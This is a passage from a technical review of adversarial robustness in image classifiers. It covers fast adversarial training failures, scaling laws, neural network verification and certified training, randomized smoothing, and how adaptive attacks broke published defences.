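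Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under attack drops abruptly to zero on both training and test images, whereas in robust overfitting it declines gradually on test images while improving on training images. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded one such collapse in a ResNet-18 around its 23rd pass through the data. Within a single pass, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the fast gradient sign method rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

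The fast gradient sign method finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds with the gradient alignment:

E[ cos( ∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y) ) ]

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. A value of 1 means that the gradient always points the same way. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The network had learned a loss surface so uneven that one step from the original image led nowhere useful. Training lowers the loss at whatever points the attack finds, so weights that spoil the attack can score as well as weights that make the network robust, just as in the toy problem above.

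In a network with one layer of four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to a single filter that had become an edge detector and amplified pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Researchers disagreed about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought that training needs perturbations from the whole permitted range, not just its corners, where every pixel moves by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by pushing every PGD perturbation out to a corner during training. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD, so variety does not seem to matter. They argue that the random start helps by shortening the perturbation, because a shorter step is less affected by curvature. With a random start, the perturbation's average ℓ2 length is about that of a plain 7/255 step. With early stopping, one-step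 training scored 45.4% with a plain 7/255 step and 45.6% with a random start.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that the random start matters because it lets training recover after a collapse begins. In its experiments, training ran without the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse occurred. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust. Both papers conclude that randomness is not essential.

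A random start doesn't prevent the collapse permanently either. In the experiments of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. At a budget of 10/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's networks ended at 0% robust accuracy despite the random start. The 2022 paper instead starts each attack from an informed perturbation, which keeps the adversarial examples effective for longer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose GradAlign, which adds a penalty when the gradients at x and x + η point in different directions. GradAlign prevented the collapse even over 200 passes, but it made one-step training about three times slower, which uses up most of the time that one-step training saves. It also didn't prevent robust overfitting.

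### From 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10

The wide network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses for its rankings. The best network RobustBench listed in July 2026 scores 75.28% on the same test.

Much of this rise has come from additional training data. After the experiments with unlabelled photographs, researchers turned to synthetic images from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. They train the generator on CIFAR-10 and can then produce as many new images as they like, so the classifier doesn't have to train on the same 50,000 photographs hundreds of times. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that earlier work had used up to 50 million synthetic images. Zekai Wang and colleagues reached 70.69%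 in 2023 with images from a better generator, and ShengYun Peng and colleagues raised this to 71.07% by changing the network's design.

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know how far more computing power could take this approach. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, using the TRADES loss with β = 5. The images came from seven generator settings of varying quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. To the results they fitted a formula, slightly rewritten here:

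loss = A / Nᵖ + B · (1 + FID)ˢ / D^q + E · (1 + FID)ʳ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. The third term remains however large both become. Only better images can reduce it, and they can't reduce it below E.

Image quality also affects how best to divide compute between a larger network and more images. With the poorest generator, the best network size grew as the 0.73 power of compute and the best number of images as the 0.27 power, so with ten times the compute, the best network was 5.4 times as large and the best number of images 1.9 times as high. With one of the better generators, the powers were 0.56 and 0.43, so the same increase in compute made the best network 3.6 times as large and the best number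 of images 2.7 times as high.

Earlier record-setting networks were far from this balance. By following the formula, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous best result with 20% less computation for training and 70% less for inference. Their best network trained on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The same formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. The exact ceiling could easily be wrong, because the extrapolation spans almost nine orders of magnitude, but it is still strong evidence that scaling up this recipe alone is impractical.

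Bartoldson and colleagues then showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that people would label only about 90% of attacked test images correctly, because the perturbation has changed what the rest seem to show. In one example, people no longer agreed that a picture of a horse showed a horse. The benchmark keeps the original label, so a network that agreed with human judgement would be marked wrong on these images. If the estimate is right, such images account for more than a third of the 26% that their best network gets wrong.

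The human study was small, and its images came from attacks on an adversarially trained network. Such attacks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks, according to work by Gaziv and colleagues that Bartoldson and colleagues cite. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a budget of 8/255 never changes the true label. It is compatible with the wide spacing between classes that Yang and colleagues measured, because a blurry 32-by-32 picture can become ambiguous long before it matches a real photograph from another class.

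The 75.28% record belongs to *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. Before each activation function (the nonlinear step in a layer), it inserts an operation that ignores small departures from a channel's average value:

v becomes μ if |v − μ| ≤ kσ, and stays v otherwise

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the training set, and k is a constant shared by the whole network. With μ = 0.5, σ = 0.2 and k = 0.25, every value between 0.45 and 0.55 becomes 0.5. An attacker can no longer use small variations in that range.

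The operation is flat around the mean, so it passes no gradient there, and some of the gain could come from hindering gradient attacks. The Square Attack in AutoAttack partly checks for this, but an attack designed for this operation would test it better. The record is only about a point above Bartoldson and colleagues' 74%, so it accounts for little of the rise since 2017.

### The gap to ordinary networks

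Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary network would have achieved. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated the difference for all 186 adversarially trained networks in RobustBench, the newest from 2024. The paper compares each network with the best ordinary network on public leaderboards and with an ordinary network of the same design. The same-design comparison comes closer to isolating the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

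Bunzel matched the designs by hand and looked up published accuracies instead of training new networks. Of the 186 networks, 90 have an exact match, 94 have an approximate match to a related design, and two have no match. The gaps in the table are averages in percentage points.

| Test | Networks | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to matched design | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
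| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The gap of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, is probably too large. For the most robust CIFAR-100 network, Bunzel reports 75.13% clean accuracy and a gap of 20.21 points, which implies that the matched ordinary network scores 95.34%. Bunzel gives the same figure for that substitute design on CIFAR-10, but WideResNet-28-10, a similar design, scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The average of 14.0 points from exact matches is therefore safer to use, although it covers only ten networks.

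On CIFAR-10, the approximate matches may instead understate the gap. Bunzel compares WideResNet-70-16, which is often used for adversarial training, with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. An ordinary network of the larger design might well do better than the smaller one, which would widen the gap. The comparison also mixes training methods, since about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ test used extra data.

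Clean accuracy has risen along with robustness. The 2018 entry, from Mądry and colleagues, has 87.14% clean accuracy, and the average for 2024 entries is 91.42%. The *MeanSparse* record holder has 93.6%, so it beats the 2018 network on both measures. At least part of the original loss of accuracy therefore came from too little data and too small a network, as Yang and colleagues' measurements had suggested, rather than from an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. The remaining loss is still large for anyone choosing a network to use. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison is 99.5% accurate, so the record holder makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images.

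## Robustness that can be proved

Attacks can only put an upper limit on robust accuracy. A lower limit comes from certificates, each of which is a proof that no perturbation within a stated bound changes a network's label for a particular image.

A network is robust on image x if its smallest margin within the budget, here measured in logits, is positive:

m = min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ Z(x + δ)_y − max_{i≠y} Z(x + δ)_i ]

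An attack finds one permitted image, whose margin is at or above m. A verifier, a program that searches for certificates, computes a lower bound on m. Suppose the best attack reaches a margin of 0.8. If a verifier proves that m is at least 0.1, the image has a certificate. If it proves only that m is at least −0.3, the question stays open, because the network may be fragile or the bound may be too loose.

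Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a certificate exists. It follows that

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

A certificate holds for one network, one image, one norm and one ε. It gives no guarantee for the next photograph.

### Searching the on-off patterns

Since a ReLU sets negative values to zero, it is always either on or off. Within each pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find its smallest margin. An exact verifier could therefore check every pattern and take the smallest margin overall.

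This small network computes |x₁ − x₂| with two ReLUs:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Let both inputs range from 0.4 to 0.6. If only the first unit is on, the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.2. If only the second is on, the output is x₂ − x₁, again at most 0.2. The other two patterns can occur only where x₁ = x₂, and the output there is 0, so the true maximum is 0.2.

With n ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested their solver on the networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. The solver lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairs them as it goes (*Conv-Reluplex*,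 2026). It splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only when necessary, and often no split is needed.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. One way to see the difficulty is to encode the logic problem 3-SAT as a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or not b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(b − a − c) gives 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. Between 0 and 1, the expression ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only at the endpoints, so two more units per variable rule out the values in between. A formula with v variables and k clauses then needs k + 2v ReLUs, and a fast verifier for all networks would also be a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner,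 Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks of this size, which are useful for catching faulty verifiers because the right answers are known in advance.

Current exact verifiers take exponential time in the worst case, but NP-completeness alone does not show that every possible algorithm must be that slow.

### Interval and linear bounds

Interval bound propagation is much cheaper than an exact search. It carries a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network, one layer at a time. If the inputs to a layer with weights W and constants b have midpoints c and half-widths r, the outputs have

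midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

In the example, both inputs have midpoint 0.5 and half-width 0.1. Each difference has midpoint 0 and half-width 0.2, so it lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 0.2. Adding the two gives an upper limit of 0.4, twice the true maximum. Each unit's limits are correct, but their sum is too high because the two units cannot both be large at once. Such errors can build up from layer to layer.

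Linear relaxation keeps track of how units depend on the input. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, two straight lines enclose its output:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

With l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, the upper line is 0.5z + 0.1. For the two units together this gives

f(x) ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 + 0.5(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1 = 0.2

The input terms cancel and the bound is exact. The lower lines show why the slope α matters. With the same slope for both units, the terms cancel again and give the true minimum of 0. With slopes of 1 and 0, the bound is only −0.2.

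CROWN (2018) carries lines like these through a whole network. Its successor, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to choose the slopes that give the tightest bound. In larger networks, even the best lines usually leave a gap, so a failed proof with either method does not mean an adversarial example exists.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound closes that gap by combining the fast bounds with the exact search. The verifier first bounds the margin over all permitted images. If the lower bound is positive, it has a certificate. Otherwise it picks an undecided ReLU, splits the problem into the case where the unit is on and the case where it is off, and bounds each case again. It discards every case whose lower bound is positive and splits the rest. Verifiers usually run an attack as well, since a single adversarial example disproves robustness.

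If the first unit in the example is on, then x₁ ≥ x₂. The second unit's input is then at most zero, so that unit is off and the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.2. The case where the first unit is off is symmetric. Two cases are therefore enough instead of four, but only if the verifier uses the assumption about one unit when it bounds the other. β-CROWN does this efficiently. Later work added cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that exclude combinations of values no real input could produce. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods and runs them on graphics processors.

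A larger ε widens every interval and leaves more ReLUs undecided. Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so the difficulty depends on the weights and ε as well as the number of ReLUs.

### Training networks for verification

Ordinary adversarial training produces networks that resist attacks but are hard to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. It was 41.62% accurate under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified none of the first 500 test images. At 2/255, another such network was 73.26% accurate under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 1.2% of the first 500 images. These networks may be nearly as robust as the attack results suggest, but nobody can currently prove that they are.

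Certified training changes the weights so that the bounds become tighter. Adversarial training uses the loss that an attack finds, which may be lower than the true worst case, while certified training uses a loss calculated from the verifier's bounds, which may be higher:

L_attack ≤ L_worst ≤ L_bound

Minimising L_bound discourages weights that make the intervals grow. In the small example, training would use the interval bound of 0.4 even though the true maximum is 0.2. One method, IBP-R, acts directly on the linear relaxation, in which the two lower lines, with slopes 0 and 1, and the upper line enclose a triangle of area u·|l|/2. IBP-R penalises a quantity proportional to this area. Once a unit is always on or always off for the permitted images, the penalty is zero and a verifier does not need to split the unit.

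Early in training the intervals are too wide to be useful, so ε usually starts at zero and rises gradually to its target. Researchers were surprised to find that training with interval bounds produces better networks than training with tighter relaxations. De Palma attributes the result to the smoother and more continuous loss that intervals produce.

Training on interval bounds alone costs a great deal of clean accuracy. Newer methods therefore mix the two losses. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

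(1 − α) · L_attack + α · L_bound

where α is a mixing weight, unrelated to the slopes above. De Palma used α = 0.004 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255, so the bounds had far more influence at the larger budget. Another method, SABR, calculates interval bounds only for a small box around an adversarial example. That box does not cover every permitted perturbation, so the training loss is no proof, and the finished network still needs a proper verifier.

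### Certified accuracy beside attack results

De Palma's own method, CC-Dist, trains a network with a similar mixture and also trains its last hidden layer to resemble that of an adversarially trained network. The table gives averages over six runs, and all budgets are ℓ∞. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and TinyImageNet has images of the same size in 200 classes.

| Test | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
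|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the proved accuracy of these networks is within 1.4 points of their accuracy under attack, so their robust accuracy is known almost exactly. It is also low compared with that of the leading adversarially trained network, which correctly classifies 75.28% of images under AutoAttack at the same budget and 93.6% of unaltered images.

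SortNet has the highest certified accuracy that De Palma lists for this test, 40.39%, with 54.84% clean accuracy. It is designed so that no class score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. If each pixel changes by at most ε, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most 2ε. At ε = 8/255, any image whose top score leads the next by more than 0.063 can therefore be certified without a search.

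Progress at this budget has nearly stopped. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*) tuned four methods based on interval bounds with equal care and compared the best trade-offs each achieved between clean and certified accuracy. At 8/255, the oldest method, plain interval training, was still among the best when clean accuracy mattered more. At 2/255, and on TinyImageNet at 1/255, the newer methods were clearly ahead, and better tuning improved on the published results for SABR and MTL-IBP.

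Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly use the test images to choose training settings, as De Palma did. When Kaulen's team used separate images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10. The certificates for individual images remain valid, but the averages overstate how well the methods would do on new photographs.

### The verification competition

Since 2020, an annual competition has compared verifiers on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each question. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Eight teams entered in 2025, and α,β-CROWN finished ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT to win, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

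In 2026, α,β-CROWN won again. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108, and PyRAT came third. The questions cover much more than image robustness, and nearly a third concern very small networks that classify sentences, so the 94% overstates how well verifiers handle image classifiers.

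Verifiers have become much faster at answering the ACAS Xu questions since Reluplex. The first attempts took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question.

A harder test in the same competition used six networks that had undergone certified training. Its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, first ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The table shows the four CIFAR-10 networks.

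| Network and budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255 the wide network looks less robust, possibly only because the verifier ran out of time on some images. If those are the only images it left undecided, the wide network's robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61% and the standard network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%, so either could be more robust.

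Kaulen then picked 60 questions across the six networks, including 18 that had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN, the best verifier, settled 38 of them (63.3%), with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that runs PGD and then tries linear bounds without any splitting, also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs. On these questions, α,β-CROWN's extra computation proved that other images had no adversarial examples, but it found no more adversarial examples than an ordinary attack.

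This computation takes a long time. Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer after using more than 800 hours of computing in total. De Palma's verification of ImageNet64 networks took roughly 12 days, and De Palma accepts that such verifiers are too slow to check each input of a system in use. A shorter time limit can save many of these hours. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, the total for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours, and the ranking of the best networks did not change.

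Size also makes networks harder to verify, though the number of parameters is a poor guide to the difficulty. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, but some of those properties allow changes to only a single pixel. The competition's vision transformers, which use the attention mechanism found in language models, have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. They correctly label only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

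### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for networks of any size, because it uses only the labels they return. Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn a network f into a new classifier g that takes a vote over noisy copies of the image:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + η) = c, where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

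Every pixel value gets independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. If the winning class has probability p, above one half, then g keeps its label for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst arrangement of the classes. Among all regions that catch the noisy copies with probability p, a shift of the image lowers that probability most when the region has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. The boundary then lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. In the example, a shift of 0.3 towards the boundary lowers the winning class's share from 90% to about 75%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where another class could win. Under any other arrangement, the winning class keeps at least as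 large a share after the same shift.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples and allows for chance. Suppose all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability p¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.1% when p is 0.999931. With 99.9% confidence, then, p is at least 0.999931, and

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(0.999931) ≈ 3.8σ

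With 100,000 samples, no larger radius can be certified for any image, however robust the classifier is. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million samples, all classified the same way. A larger σ also raises the limit, but the network must then classify noisier images, which tends to lower its accuracy.

The guarantee applies to the vote g, not the original network f, and unlike an exact proof, it has a small chance of being wrong. An attacker can use the same calculation to measure the strength of an altered image. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures it by the radius around the image within which g is certified to keep giving the same wrong label.

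### Norms, rounding and faulty software

A certificate in one norm can guarantee very little in another. Changing each of an image's d values by ε produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.64 therefore covers all ℓ∞ perturbations only up to size 0.64/√d, which is about 3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 0.4/255 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values. Conversely, an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 covers all ℓ2 perturbations only up to length 0.031. Neither certificate covers changes outside its norm ball, such as a rotation or a sticker.

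Rounding can undermine a proof even for images inside the ball. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs on a computer that rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore classify an image near the decision boundary differently. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on ordinary processors, but this is not standard practice.

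The competition used to accept counterexamples that broke the limits, as long as they stayed within a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues point out, this meant one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would count as right. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers run it through one fixed version of the network software. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the result cannot count against another verifier's proof.

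Verifiers can also have bugs. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN. One benchmark contains adversarial examples that its designers hid from standard attacks, to catch verifiers that report false proofs. The organisers eventually want to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

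## How published defences failed under attacks designed for them

Most published defences come without certificates, and the evidence for them is that some attack failed. This evidence is weak because a better attack might succeed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that for any attack, someone can build a fragile network that stops it. For example, rounding an ordinary network's logits very finely makes every gradient zero or undefined, so PGD fails. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by removing the rounding step before computing the gradient.

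Researchers therefore use adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of a particular defence. Four re-evaluations between 2017 and 2022 applied such attacks to 41 published methods and evaded or weakened 39 of them. The two exceptions were forms of adversarial training.

### Obfuscated gradients

Obfuscated gradients make gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

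- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. They come from operations without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or from numerical errors like those in defensive distillation.
- Stochastic gradients change from one query to the next because the defence alters the image or the network at random. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, such as repeated passes through a generative model. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size. If each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows nearly 14,000-fold.

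Some test results suggest that a defence's gradients are not useful to an attacker. These include a one-step attack succeeding more often than an iterative one, an attacker without the weights succeeding more often than one who has them, and random sampling finding adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. It is also a warning sign if a larger budget does not make attacks more successful, or if an unlimited one does not let them always succeed. Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not reveal every case, but other researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of them as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

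### Smooth stand-ins and averaged gradients

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to deal with shattered gradients. A network computes its output in a forward pass, and its gradient in a backward pass that goes through the same steps in reverse. BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the step that shatters the gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly.

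Many defences apply a clean-up function g to the image before classifying it, and g(x) is usually close to x. The stand-in can then be the identity function, whose derivative is 1, which gives

∇ₓ L(g(x), y) ≈ ∇L, evaluated at the image g(x)

Suppose g rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. A pixel at 0.43 becomes 0.4, and a tiny change to it has no effect, so the true gradient is zero. BPDA uses the gradient at 0.4 instead. If that gradient is positive, the attack raises the pixel a little at each step, and once the value passes 0.45, the network receives 0.5. Because the gradient is approximate, the attack often needs more steps than usual. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on the forward pass too, the attack became far less effective or failed.

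For random defences, the standard method is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker does not know which random transformation t the defence will draw, but does know how it draws them, and can average the gradient over k draws:

∇ₓ E[ L(t(x), y) ] ≈ (1/k) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(tⱼ(x), y)

The attack makes new draws at every step. Averaging 40 independent gradients reduces the random error by a factor of about six.

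### Ten detectors, 2017

By 2017, researchers were trying to detect and reject adversarial examples because so many attempts to classify them correctly had failed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, using their attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. Six detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attack that ignored the detector. Against attacks designed to evade them, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

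Some detectors were separate networks with a score D(x) that is positive when the detector flags an image. Carlini and Wagner combined such a detector with the classifier by adding an extra class, whose logit is

(D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ Z(x)ᵢ

An attacker can treat the classifier and detector as one model with an extra class, which has the highest logit whenever the detector flags an image. An attack that makes an ordinary class win therefore fools the classifier and evades the detector together. One detector caught 98% of the MNIST attacks aimed only at the classifier, but the combined attack succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 distance from the original image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

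Another detector worked because of a peculiarity of MNIST. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel noticed that adversarial images differ from ordinary ones in their last principal components, the directions in which ordinary images vary least. On MNIST, these directions mostly describe the border pixels. These pixels are almost always zero in real digits, but attacks change them slightly. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference between adversarial and ordinary images on CIFAR-10.

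The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the network (dropout) and rejected images for which the network's answers varied too much. The combined attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner found that the detector's uncertainty score made the objective very hard to optimise because it used probabilities instead of logits. They then averaged the ordinary logit loss over several fixed random draws of dropout, and 98% of attacks succeeded. The detector still provided some protection, since perturbations on CIFAR-10 had to be about five times as large, though people could not see them.

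### Nine defences from one conference, 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined the papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine methods relied on obfuscated gradients. Under each paper's own threat model, their attacks broke six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly. Defense-GAN replaces an image of a digit with the closest match that a generative model can produce, and the attack succeeded on 45% of images. The claims for the other two methods, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it, held up.

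The table compares some of the original claims with the new results. The budget was 0.031 in the ℓ∞ norm, except for pixel restoration and quilting, which used an ℓ2 limit.

| Defence | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Pixel restoration and quilting, ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
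| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as computationally impossible, but an attack using EOT did this by sampling the patterns. Quilting rebuilds an image from patches of clean ones. Its designers told Athalye and colleagues that it might be stronger against a weaker attacker, one who did not know the exact process.

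Jacob Buckman and colleagues designed thermometer encoding to break the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. The encoding replaces each pixel value x with a row of l zeros and ones, in which entry k is 1 if x > k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Small changes to x usually leave the row unchanged, so ordinary gradient attacks fail. Buckman and colleagues wrote an attack for these discrete inputs and used it for testing and adversarial training.

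The researchers missed a warning sign in their own results. Images altered to fool a different network lowered the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each entry with the ramp min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), which rises steadily once x passes the threshold. Without adversarial training, the network's accuracy fell to 1% at half the usual budget and 0% at the full budget. The adversarially trained version's accuracy fell to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. That version had been trained against the weak special attack, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

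### Thirteen defences with better tests, 2020

Two years later, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and used only known techniques to show that each was less robust than claimed. The sample was not random, but they reported on every defence they had selected. The designers of twelve defences confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

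One defence, by Tianyu Pang and colleagues, trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes. A perturbation that fools one network should be less likely to fool the others. Pang and colleagues reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01. They had tried many attacks, but several were similar to PGD and took only ten steps of ε/10. Ten such steps can move a pixel by at most ε, so a pixel that a random start places at one end of its permitted range can get no further than its original value.

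Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack in stages.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack, starting from misclassified images | 5% |
| More attempts with the second attack | 0% |

Pang and colleagues reported that, at ε = 0.02, their defence scored 30.4%, compared with 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained network, and PGD was less effective than the same attack without a random start. Tramèr and colleagues took both results as signs that the attacks had stopped too early.

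Other evaluations used a suitable method at the wrong stage of the attack. Mixup inference blends the input with random images and averages the network's answers. Its designers ran several attacks, each ineffective, and averaged the resulting perturbations. When Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the blending at every step, accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the same network's 42.5% without the defence.

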